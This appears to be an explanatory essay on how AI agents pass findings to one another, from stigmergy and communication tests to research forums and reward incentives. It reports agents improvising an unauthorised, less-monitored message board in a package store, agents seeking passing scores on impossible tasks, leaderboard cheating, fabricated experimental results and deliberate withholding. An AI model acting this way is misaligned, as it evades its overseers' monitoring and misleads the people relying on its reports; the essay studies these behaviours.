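# How AI agents share findings with one another, and how channels between them arise in training

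## Agents, traces, messages and shared venues

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line. Developers often run many agents side by side, and those agents can pass results to one another if there is a place where one can write and another can read. That place may be a forum or archive that the developers built for the purpose, or ordinary infrastructure, such as a store of software packages, that nobody thought of as a means of communication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best documented example, the July board, which was a message board that OpenAI's agents improvised inside a package store in July 2026.

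An agent works in a loop. At each step, the model receives its instructions, the task and a record of what it has done so far, and it returns an action, such as a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to end. Each run has its own record, so when many copies of a model work on separate tasks, what one copy finds out stays with that copy unless something passes it to the others.

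Runs usually take place in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers that limit what an agent's commands can access. OpenAI switches off internet access for some tasks, and it intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation. But sandboxes are seldom completely closed off. Programming tasks often need extra software, so OpenAI gave sandboxes access to a package service it hosted itself. If many sandboxes can reach the same service, one agent might leave something there that another finds.

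Developers run thousands of copies of a model at once partly because of reinforcement learning, training that makes behaviour more likely when it earned a high score (the reward). The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model based on the score. A single score gives little information about what the model did well or badly, so the method needs a great many attempts, and it is quickest to make them in parallel. The same process also strengthens tricks that raise the score in ways the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Testing a finished model takes many runs too. For example, ExploitGym, which OpenAI used in 2026, is a set of 898 security tasks. A trained model is a file, so running another copy takes only computing time.

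### What can pass between agents

A trace is anything an agent leaves behind that others can see, such as a file, a line in a log or a changed setting, whether or not it was meant for them. A message is a trace that an agent leaves so that another agent will read it and act on it. A channel is any path by which one agent's traces can reach another agent, and a shared venue is a place that many agents can both write to and read from. A channel depends on how somebody connected the computers, so it can exist for months before any agent uses it to send a message.

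To send a direct message, an agent has to know that the recipient exists. In a fraction of its runs, OpenAI lets an agent delegate parts of a task to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. An agent can also post in a shared venue without addressing anyone in particular. Any number of agents can read the post, and the writer may have finished before the first reader arrives. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a system of this sort for writing software, in which some agents report bugs on a project board, others pick up the reports and propose fixes, and reviewing agents decide which fixes to accept.

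Both of these are approved channels, meaning that the developers gave them to the agents for the task. An improvised channel is one that agents make out of something provided for another purpose. Approved and improvised channels may be technically identical. A shared folder is an approved channel if the instructions tell agents to post their findings there, and an improvised one if the developers provided it for temporary files and the agents started posting findings there anyway. The difference is permission and, usually, how closely the channel is monitored, since developers who set up a board know to assign a monitor to it (a person or program that reads agents' messages, actions or reasoning to find unwanted behaviour). Agents exchanging messages is not in itself a sign of trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that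 hosts AI models and data, runs spaces where people can send their agents to work together over a shared board.

Agents can also change what other agents do without communicating. Suppose one run fills a disk that fifty others use, and all fifty have to switch to a method that needs less storage. Biologists distinguish influence from communication in animals too. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* sets out Scott-Phillips's definition, by which an act is a signal if it affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response also evolved. Filling the disk is like pushing another animal, which makes it move but is not a signal.

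### Stigmergy

The oldest account of coordination through a shared place is about insects. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild their nests. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, describes why this needed explaining: a colony looks highly organised, yet each insect seems to work alone. Grassé proposed that termites respond to the half-built nest. Workers carry soil pellets that give off a pheromone, a scent to which other workers respond. They drop the first pellets at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent draws more workers, whose pellets strengthen the scent, and a pillar forms. If there are too few termites, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms.

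Theraulaz and Bonabeau make a point about wasps that carries over rather well to software. A wasp that cannot distinguish its own building work from another wasp's can continue either, so two solitary builders at one nest may in principle end up cooperating by accident. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) accordingly defines stigmergy as work leaving a trace in the environment that stimulates further work by the same agent or by another.

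*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where language-model agents coordinate through the traces they leave. Termites coordinate this way too, but a termite reacts to the strength of a scent, while a language model can read a note and reason about who left it. A single sentence may therefore have the same effect as a termite colony's heap of pellets. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) cites older research that had already widened the idea for this reason, from marks that ants follow to objects in the environment through which deliberating agents interact.

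### Three tests for communication

Stigmergy is too broad to define communication, since an agent that tidies up after another is coordinating with it in Heylighen's sense. Three questions narrow it down: whether the writer meant the trace to be read, whether another agent read it, and whether that agent's behaviour changed as a result.

The questions resemble a distinction that Lowe, Foerster and colleagues drew in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) for agents that learn to signal through reinforcement learning. They require both "positive signaling", where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and "positive listening", where a message changes how the receiver acts. In simple games, they found agents whose messages revealed their next move but had no effect on the other player. Their signaling condition is weaker than the first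 test, because messages can show this correlation without being meant for a reader. Reading a message also differs from acting on it. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it.

There is some evidence, though not conclusive, that can help show whether an agent "meant" something to be read. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer (the chain of thought), and that text may mention a reader. One can also check whether the agent writes less when it has reason to think that nobody will look.

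### Four hard cases

An agent might save an intermediate figure in a folder to avoid losing it, and a second agent might then find and use it. This trace meets the tests of uptake and changed behaviour but not that of intention, at least if the first agent was only keeping notes for itself.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents at a time received short sums and a store where they could save values under names of their choice. The instructions presented the store as the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four were using the same one. Two of the four each held half of a problem. In one trial, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, the second had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, which neither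 could work out alone. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both partners answered correctly in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher ran the test on a separately built version. When the researchers gave each agent a private store but kept the same instructions, both partners answered correctly in 0 of 50 trials in each version, so the earlier correct answers depended on the agents reading each other's entries.

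The agents were more likely keeping notes than trying to communicate. At least one of the two partners saved its half of the problem in 50 of 50 trials, whether the store was shared or private. The agents could not tell these conditions apart, so this shows only that the writing did not depend on there being actual readers. An agent that wrongly imagined readers would have done the same. But the agents' recorded reasoning also suggests note-keeping. Among 381 agents that held half a problem and read another agent's entry, Abrahamsson and colleagues found 21 whose reasoning mentioned any other party, and none of the 21 was a GPT-6 Astra agent. The set-up was small and rather artificial, and the task text itself supplied the names to look under, so these numbers are not a reliable guide to rates in messier work.

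Suppose a package service keeps a public log of what its users download, and an agent sees that dozens of others downloaded a certain tool and downloads it too. Again, a reader acted on what it found, but this time nobody wrote a note. If this counted as communication, every trace would count as a message. *The Indexical Voice*, which deals with vocal communication in humans and other primates, would call the log entries cues, information that is "given off", as opposed to signals, information that is "given".

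A request that nobody answers has the opposite profile. For example, an agent might post in a shared folder that it needs a missing data file and get no reply. The post is a message, since its writer left it for others to act on. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver may ignore even an informative signal. The lack of a reply is hard to interpret, though. Perhaps nobody opened the folder, or somebody read the request and moved on. A reader may also have learned from the request that the file was missing for everyone and given up its own search. In that case, the request passed all three tests without its writer knowing.

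In the last case, which involves no trace, two copies of one model in separate sandboxes reach the same unusual idea within minutes of each other. Identical models often give similar answers to similar problems, which can look like collusion from outside. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* lists this as a rival explanation to rule out before inferring coordination. It also cites findings that language models can settle on the same obvious choice without any channel between them, though in one of those studies they became less able to do so when there were more than a few interchangeable agents.

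Similar habits can even make agents appear to share findings when they don't. In the trial with the digit sums, the other two agents were working on unrelated number sequences, and both saved their results under the name "eighth_term". The second entry replaced the first. When the first agent went back for its own result, 52, it found 77, noted that the figure was wrong and submitted 52. A log would show that one agent had read another's entry. Researchers can settle such cases as Abrahamsson and colleagues did with the private store, by cutting the path and checking whether the agents still match.

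### How a trace becomes a message

None of the verdicts above depended on what the file contained. Its writer could have left the same figure in the folder for a colleague. In *Stigmergic Cues and their Uses in Coordination*, Tummolini, Mirolli and Castelfranchi (2009) modelled how a trace that is only a sign of what a creature did becomes a message. Their simulated creatures evolve in a world of safe and poisonous fruit, where their behaviour leaves traces. In the first stage, each creature looks after itself. In the second, creatures adjust to the traces of others, and in the third, they act partly to tell others what kind of fruit is around.

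Sharing depends as much on agents' reading habits as on their writing habits. In most of the experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the instructions told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that phrase, GPT-6 Astra agents still saved their halves in 28 of 50 trials in one version and 23 of 50 in the other, but they stopped going back to look. In each version, an agent read another's entry in only 1 trial of 50, although the store was open to all of them throughout.

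OpenAI describes a similar start to the unauthorised communication in its own training runs. Often an agent left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents noticed it, which often led them to realise they could use the same system to work together. After that, an agent that saves a note there can expect another agent to find it, and if it writes the note for that reader, the note is a message.

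## Venues built for agents to share results

Developers who want agents to use one another's findings can set up a shared venue instead of relying on agents to come across each other's notes by chance. They can tell the agents about the venue and decide in advance who may post, what a post contains, how readers find posts and who checks them.

### Blackboard systems

Programmers faced these choices long before language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, split the work among separate programs called knowledge sources, which handled tasks such as identifying syllables, identifying words and applying grammar. The programs read from and wrote to a shared data store, the blackboard, rather than calling each other directly. Each entry on the blackboard was a hypothesis about a stretch of the recording, with a credibility rating. If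 one program proposed a word, the grammar program could predict which words might come next, and a third program could then compare those predictions with the sound. Several programs could usually add something at any point, so a scheduler chose which to run next.

Hearsay-II's designers fixed the format of every entry, so programs didn't have to interpret one another's wording. Language-model agents mostly write free text, which can express almost any finding but may leave out something the reader needs.

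### An archive of papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an archive modelled on the preprint servers where scientists post papers before peer review. Its users are "laboratories", each a group of agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer. A laboratory reads earlier work, plans and runs experiments, and writes up the results as a paper. As soon as it uploads the paper, every other laboratory can retrieve it.

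The software extracts the text and basic details of each uploaded paper and adds them to the database. When a laboratory submits a search query, the software converts the query and every stored paper into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's. People did the checking, inspecting the code and its output before Schmidgall and Moor reported an accuracy.

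### Forums with code and scores

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses shorter posts and more automatic checking. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Anthropic explains that the weak teacher stands in for humans, who may one day have to oversee models more capable than themselves. Each agent had its own sandbox and could post findings to a forum, upload a copy of its code and send its model's predictions to an outside program for scoring. The developers kept the forum and the uploaded code outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident.

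In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) added a written plan and a review before each experiment. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train bad habits, such as deception, out of small models. An agent wrote a "mini-paper" that set out its method, training data and reasons for expecting the method to work, but no results. One monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. A second monitor rejected the method if the code differed from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. After these checks, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The score appeared on the forum with the code and the original paper, which the agent could no longer edit to fit the outcome. A leaderboard ranked all the methods.

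### Boards open to anyone's agents

In 2026, Hugging Face and Google's Gemma team ran a challenge, open to outsiders' agents, to make a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, run faster. An agent joined by reading a file of instructions and registering. Each agent could write freely only in its own storage area. A server copied messages, results and files from there to a central area that all the agents could read, so one careless or hostile participant could not erase everybody's work. Tags and inboxes helped agents find messages meant for them. In six days, more than 100 agents exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions.

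The agents did some of the checking themselves. The rules set a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a reference text, to stop agents from gaining speed by damaging the model. Several agents noticed that an entry could stay within the limit and still damage the model. They objected on the board, and the organisers added two tests of knowledge and reasoning for the leading entries. The fastest entry raised the model's output from roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per second to 491.8, but its scores on these tests fell by 15 and 40 points. Another group reached 315 tokens per second with scores close to the original model's.

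Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment on all sorts of subjects and vote on one another's posts, much as people do on Reddit. The agents aren't working on a common task, so there is no score to separate useful posts from popular ones. The number of posts is therefore weak evidence that agents are building on each other's work.

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, deliberately gave popularity no weight. Their venue, built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, stores each post in Git, a tool that programmers use to keep every version of their code. Agents label a post as a result, an insight, a hypothesis, a verification and so on, and link it to the posts it builds on. Each post then earns a score from the posts that other accounts attach directly to it:

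score of a post = sum of the weights of direct follow-ups by other accounts

An ordinary follow-up adds 5 to a result's score, a successful reproduction adds 20, a partial one adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 20. A result with two ordinary follow-ups and one successful reproduction would score 30. An endorsement without new work adds nothing, and neither does building on one's own post.

### Separating sharing from computation

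Comparing a group of agents that share results with a single agent can overstate the benefit of sharing. Three agents with a shared board will usually beat one agent working alone, but so might the best of three agents that never communicate, because they get three attempts. A fair comparison uses the same number of isolated agents and, ideally, the same amount of computation.

The *AgentRxiv* experiments meet this standard in part. Schmidgall and Moor asked a single laboratory to write 40 papers on better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to solve the 500 maths problems in the MATH-500 test. For each paper, the laboratory read five of its own earlier papers and five by humans. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the laboratory could read only the human papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers. Both versions had the same task and procedure,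 so the difference suggests that access to earlier findings helped, though those findings were all the laboratory's own.

Sharing between laboratories added less. When three laboratories worked in parallel and read each other's papers, their best method reached 79.8%, and the three averaged 78.7%. Three others working alone averaged 77.4%. The gap of 1.3 points is six or seven problems out of 500, and every laboratory picked its best result on those same problems, so luck could easily account for it. The parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory had needed 23. They cost $279.60 in total, against $92.00 for the single laboratory, because they produced three times as many papers.

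The results from Anthropic's forums are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of sharing either. In the nine-agent experiment, a score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Wen and colleagues don't report a run without the forum, so much of the result could come from the model and the number of attempts.

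Chen and colleagues did remove the forum, in a test on sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). They measured how far the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Agents with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap, and agents that could not see one another's results closed 17.1%. However, each figure comes from one run, and results varied by more than this 6.2-point difference when the researchers repeated a condition. In another run, agents without internet access, but with the forum and a prepared summary of the literature, closed 29.4%. Taken at face value, this would mean that internet access hurt about as much as the forum helped, which would be an odd conclusion. At about $4 per agent-hour for the model, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost around $960, excluding GPUs, so more repeats seem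 affordable.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that sharing itself can help. The researchers compared teams of identical agents with equal numbers of isolated ones. Team members wrote to a common log, recorded measured results on a board, and could read each other's posts while still working. One task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, in which players have to discover the rules and the goal. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves few of these games, because newer models leave too little room for improvement. The other tasks were to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle and to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy.

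| Task in Park and colleagues | Best of the isolated agents | Agents with a shared log |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, three agents (games solved) | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, five agents (games solved) | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, three hours (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, up to 72 hours (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit recogniser, four agents, 96 hours (smaller is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

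Teams and isolated agents had equal budgets in the games, but the budget limited only their moves, not their reasoning, and the teams wrote nearly twice as much text. Park and colleagues therefore also asked how many isolated agents it would take to match a team of five. It would take 33, which together would write 4.9 times as much text as the team. So more computation alone does not explain the teams' advantage on these games.

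The gains from teamwork were concentrated in a few games. Teams of five ever solved only four of the 25 games, and they made less progress than isolated agents on seven. The largest gain was on a game that teams of five solved 65% of the time and a single agent failed in all 64 attempts. The team instructions also told agents to choose different approaches and to adopt a colleague's only when it was clearly better. Isolated agents had no colleagues to differ from, so the experiment tests the whole team procedure rather than the log alone.

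Two smaller studies also suggest that sharing helps. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared pairs of agents with and without a shared memory, running each setup three times. The pairs with the memory improved faster, reached a higher average score, and had a smaller gap between the better and the worse agent. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the training of a language model without access to each other's work. They found separate improvements that could not be combined. They finished slightly behind the full system, in which agents share their work, but that system had also run for longer.

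Sharing can also lower performance. Reading and writing posts takes effort, and in the games isolated agents did better until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. In two games that normally favoured teams, Park and colleagues divided one agent's moves among five agents, and the team did worse than a single agent with the same total number of moves. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not reliably tell which of two partial solutions was better, two agents that could communicate did no better than two separate attempts. The researchers also cite an Anthropic study in which coordinated agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but searched more widely and used more tokens. In the area that both groups searched, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

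### Duplicated work and early convergence

Agents that share a venue can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run of CORAL, a system in which four agents shared their attempts and notes while improving a piece of software. Two of the agents implemented the same feature because one had read the log only at the start of its session, before the other had submitted anything. The same two agents then duplicated a second feature, although one had posted a note claiming it. The other would have seen the claim only if it had gone back to that note. Both duplications happened within 13 minutes, and neither duplicate improved the best score.

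Park and colleagues handled this by having each agent reserve a numbered place and declare an approach different from those already taken. The software prevented two agents from reserving the same place. Such a system is probably more reliable than asking agents to keep checking a board.

Agents can also crowd around a few ideas. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families and found that agents left to choose their own direction soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training. A second team of nine, whose agents each began with a different research direction, kept more variety and reached a higher score faster. Hugging Face's organisers saw similar crowding in the Gemma challenge, where agents avoided some of the more ambitious options, such as modifying the software that runs the model. The organisers suspected that the board caused this, since new arrivals read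 the early posts and then wrote more on the same subjects.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were copies of one model, so they might have converged without a board. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy belonged to one type, and attribute this to the dominant literature. Measuring how much a board contributes to convergence would require comparing the variety of ideas with and without one.

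It is also unclear how much crowding matters. Chen and colleagues also tested different starting points on another problem, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). They gave seven teams five different human ideas each, seven teams one idea each, and seven teams none. The teams with five ideas started with more variety, but lost it within about 20 methods and scored no better than the others. I give this more weight than the earlier result, which used only one team per condition.

 

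Zhang and colleagues used software to show when agents were crowding around similar ideas. It groups posts with similar descriptions and calculates an effective number of ideas, which equals the number of groups when they are all the same size and falls towards 1 as one group takes over. After 13 agents had concentrated on a narrow set of methods for five days, the researchers added this information to the venue and prompted eight of the agents to read it first. Within a day, agents were working on a part of the problem they had neglected. There was no comparison group, so they might have moved on anyway.

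### Wrong results and unchecked ones

Some papers from Schmidgall and Moor's laboratories contained invented results. When a program failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted the central part of the method to remove the error, or added code that printed random but realistic accuracy figures. In other cases the experiment never finished, but the paper still reported plausible numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of drafts contributed to this, because it may have favoured papers that reported higher accuracy. A laboratory that found such a paper in the archive would have had little reason to doubt it.

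Direct evidence that errors spread from post to post is limited. *BioMedArena* (2026) tested agents that worked privately on biomedical questions before they began to share findings. Performance fell when the private phase was shorter. The paper suggests that poor early findings may have misled the other agents, but it offers this only as an explanation for the lower scores.

A leaderboard can spread a different kind of error, a score that doesn't reflect a real improvement. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three. If more had, other agents would have been building on misleading scores.

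The obvious remedy is for other agents to reproduce results, but few venues encourage this. Even in *Agora*, where reproduction earns the most credit, agents published 1,703 contributions in nearly 12 days and posted 165 verifications covering 95 of them. Many of the rest were not experimental results and needed no reproduction. None of the verifications reported a failure, which could mean that the work was sound or that the checks were too lenient. The agents made progress on their task of setting up a new language model from parts of existing ones without training it, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the venue's effect would require a matched comparison.

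### What a reader without the writer's context needs

An agent that reads a post has not seen the failed attempts, half-formed plans and error messages that led to it. In Chen and colleagues' system, this was true even of an agent's own earlier work, because every new attempt began in a fresh session with only a memory file. The agents' mini-papers therefore had to include the training objective, the source of the data and the settings, and the forum kept a copy of the code. Agents posting to the board that Park and colleagues used were similarly asked to include the measured result, instructions for reproducing it, the earlier approach it came from and any known evidence against it.

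Sometimes a clear description of an idea is enough for another agent to build on it. In the packing task, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares. Its own program was slow and hardly improved the score for half an hour. A second agent read the post and wrote a new version without looking at the first agent's code, and the score passed 0.90 after it sped up the search. A third agent then extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945. The original post was useful because it explained why the earlier methods left gaps, which a leaderboard showing only scores would have omitted.

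Agents can sometimes reuse a finding without understanding it. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents training language models began to exchange their trained models after the operator told them that the team's result counted. One agent averaged two other agents' models and got the best score so far. Every later record came from combining several agents' models or from training such a combination further. The agents could test each combination on a common set of questions, so they did not need to know why it worked.

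A post helps other agents only if they find it. Wen and colleagues tried a keyword search, a search service for agents, and copying every finding into each agent's sandbox. Copying worked best, at least in their development runs, because agents that could browse came across findings they would not have known to search for. With thousands of agents, though, each would have too much to read. *Learning to Share* (2026) instead trains a memory to select what parallel teams pass on, and reports less repeated work on two sets of multi-step tasks without a loss of quality.

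## When sharing a finding pays an agent

Posting a finding uses at least some words that an agent could have used on its own task. Whether posting is worthwhile for the agent depends largely on whose score the developers count. Through reinforcement learning, a model can acquire a habit of posting without working out that posting helps its score. An evaluation normally records scores without changing the model, so agents in an evaluation act on habits from earlier training and on whatever they work out at the time.

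### Shared and separate rewards

Suppose a post costs its writer c points of score. Its readers gain G points between them, and r points come back to the writer, perhaps because a reader replies with something useful. If the developers give every agent the team's total score, the post pays when

r + G > c

If each agent receives only its own score, the post pays when

r > c

With separate rewards, the readers' gain doesn't affect the poster's score, however large it is. Developers can also choose something in between, by adding a fraction w of the other agents' gains to each agent's score. Posting then raises the agent's score when r + wG > c. With many readers, a small w can be enough. If 1,000 readers gain 0.1 points each, G is 100, so a w of 0.001 adds 0.1 points to the poster's score, which outweighs any c below 0.1.

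Competition can make r negative. If an agent's reward depends on its rank, a post that helps its rivals lowers its reward, so it does best to keep the finding to itself, even when posting it takes no effort.

### A thousand agents and one method

Here is an invented example. A thousand agents work on separate tasks, and there is one method that would solve all of them. Each agent has a 1% chance of finding it. Working alone, about 10 agents succeed on average. With a board, a single discovery is enough for everyone, and the chance that at least one agent makes it is

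1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

This assumes that the agents' attempts are independent. If the agents are copies and think so much alike that 1,000 of them amount to only 100 independent attempts, the chance falls to about 63%.

| Independent tries among 1,000 agents | Chance that someone finds the method | Average successes with a board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 634 |
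| 10 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 |

Without a board, the average is 10 in every row, because each agent still has its 1% chance. In the last row, all the copies succeed or fail together, so the board adds nothing. A board therefore helps most when agents try different things. The example assumes that agents reading the board can recognise a working method and have enough time left to use it.

If solving a task earns 1 point and posting deducts 0.01, whether an agent that has found the method should post it depends on how rewards are assigned. Under a shared reward, it should post, since about 990 other agents could each gain a point. Under separate rewards, it has already solved its own task and gains nothing when others solve theirs, so posting would only lose it 0.01 points. If every finder withholds the method for this reason, only about 10 agents succeed.

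Yet before the search began, every agent would have benefited from accepting a rule that finders must post. The rule raises an agent's chance of success from 1% to nearly 100%, and the expected loss from posting is 0.0001 points, a 1% chance of losing 0.01. But an agent has to follow the rule only after its own search succeeds, when it has nothing left to gain from the rule.

An agent with an unfinished method, by contrast, might post it in the hope that another agent completes it. If posting gives the first agent a 20% chance of success that it would not otherwise have, r is 0.2, which is more than enough to make posting worthwhile. Purely self-interested agents could therefore share partial results while withholding complete ones.

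### Asking and answering

Self-interest explains why an agent asks questions. If asking lowers its reward by 0.01 points and has a 5% chance of getting an answer worth 1 point, asking is worthwhile on average under either kind of reward. But the agent that answers also loses some reward and may get nothing in return, so self-interest doesn't explain why it answers.

The first message on the July board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the board and the agents' transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It used text patterns to sort the messages from 7 to 13 July, and counted 19,261 questions or requests and 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas. Many of the messages that shared information were not replies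 to anyone. Still, agents that only wanted to take from the board would be unlikely to share information nearly twice as often as they asked for it.

An agent can benefit from sharing an answer by attaching a question to it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a hypothetical message of the kind it saw in training, in which an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. Anyone who reads the message for the answer also sees the request. This makes the agent more likely to get an answer in return but doesn't guarantee it, since readers can use what the agent posted without replying.

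In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested what agents do when answering a request neither costs nor earns them anything. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each began with some of 100 pieces of information and had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. Agents could ask one another for pieces, and a sender kept its own copy of whatever it sent. Agents were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, but each earned money only from tasks it submitted itself. In the terms used above, c and r were both zero and G was positive.

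A simple program that always asked for information, answered requests and submitted its tasks completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65% and OpenAI's o3 17%. To find out why the models completed fewer, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, groups of o3 agents reached 95%, so they could ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and the o3 agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, they reached 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% in the same condition.

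Some of o3's withholding was deliberate, judging by its written reasoning. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's private notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", even though it would still have had the information after sharing it.

Unwillingness to share may not be the full explanation. Agents running o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, which a model that was simply unwilling to share would not have done. They reached 50% of the maximum in that game, but only 17% when the software made the requests. Perhaps the automated requests were so numerous that agents handled them badly.

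The researchers then paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, which made r positive. The output of o3 nearly tripled, while Claude Sonnet 4, which already answered most requests, did slightly worse. So a small private return can greatly improve the results of a model that withholds information, but there is no reason to expect it to help one that already shares. These models were from 2025, and their results are better evidence of how much models differ than of what current ones would do.

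### Why agents might answer without a reward

The agents on the July board behaved quite differently from o3. METR found that they usually shared information with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and that explicit trades were very rare. METR did not notice any free-riding, meaning agents concentrating on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the work that helped everyone. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions about when agents will free-ride.

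Agents probably didn't answer each other mainly to get help in return. That motive would make sense in a small group that remembers who contributed, but an agent could read the July board whether or not it had posted anything. If it were their main motive, agents should have read without contributing. They should also have stopped posting near the end of their runs, when replies could no longer help them, but METR describes agents that made an effort to pass on what they knew as their runs were ending.

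Expected return probably still explains some of the sharing. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for the same general way to get a passing score. Such an agent could gain from posting half a method, as in the invented example.

Agents may also share findings out of a habit learned in training. OpenAI believes that its agents' use of improvised channels generalised from training with its official collaboration tool, where collaborating is beneficial. If that training used a shared reward, answering would have raised an agent's reward whenever the readers gained more than the agent lost by answering, and the habit could persist in runs with separate rewards. If it did, these agents should rarely free-ride, even where doing so would raise their own reward, and models without such training should free-ride more. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the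 rewards were shared, since collaboration can also raise each agent's own score.

The habit might be to follow requests, which is narrower than a wish to help the group. An agent that has learned to carry out work for a coordinating agent might treat any request on a board as an instruction. METR also raises this possibility. Such an agent would respond to how firmly somebody asked, even if few others stood to gain, and it might do nothing useful for the group unless asked.

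General helpfulness is a simpler explanation. Developers train models to help users, and a model may extend this to other agents. If so, it should answer strangers and different models as readily as its own copies, and it should not free-ride even if it has never trained in a group. Some of the reasoning METR quotes fits this well. One agent called a step that would help only others "altruistic", and another thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair. But helpfulness towards users evidently doesn't always extend to other agents, since o3 was also trained to be helpful and still withheld information from agents it had been told to cooperate with.

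The last explanation depends on the agents being copies. An agent might reason that other copies in its position will probably make the same choice it does. In the invented example, success is nearly certain if they all share their findings but has only a 1% chance if they all withhold them, so even a selfish agent would choose to share.

This argument has two problems. First, one agent's post doesn't cause the others to post, and people disagree about whether an agent has reason to make a choice because that choice indicates what others will do. Second, the argument is weakest for an agent that has already found the method. Other finders may well choose as it does, but it no longer needs anything from them, so it has a reason to post only if it follows the rule it would have chosen before the search began.

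If agents reason this way, copies in similar positions should rarely free-ride on one another, and different models should do so more. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so one could check whether each model answered its own copies more readily than the other model's. In the passages METR quotes about helping, agents mention peers, fairness and the good of the group, but they don't argue that copies will make the same choice.

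A habit learned in multi-agent training, combined with some expected return for sharing partial findings, seems to explain the July board best. It accounts for the contrast with o3 and for the help agents gave when they had nothing to gain. But general helpfulness predicts much the same behaviour, and METR could not question the internal research model or study how its training had produced the behaviour. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and warns that these readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They may therefore have overlooked some selfish behaviour. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same group tasks, one with shared rewards and the other with separate rewards, then compare how often each answers an unfamiliar agent when answering earns it nothing.

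### Signals when interests coincide

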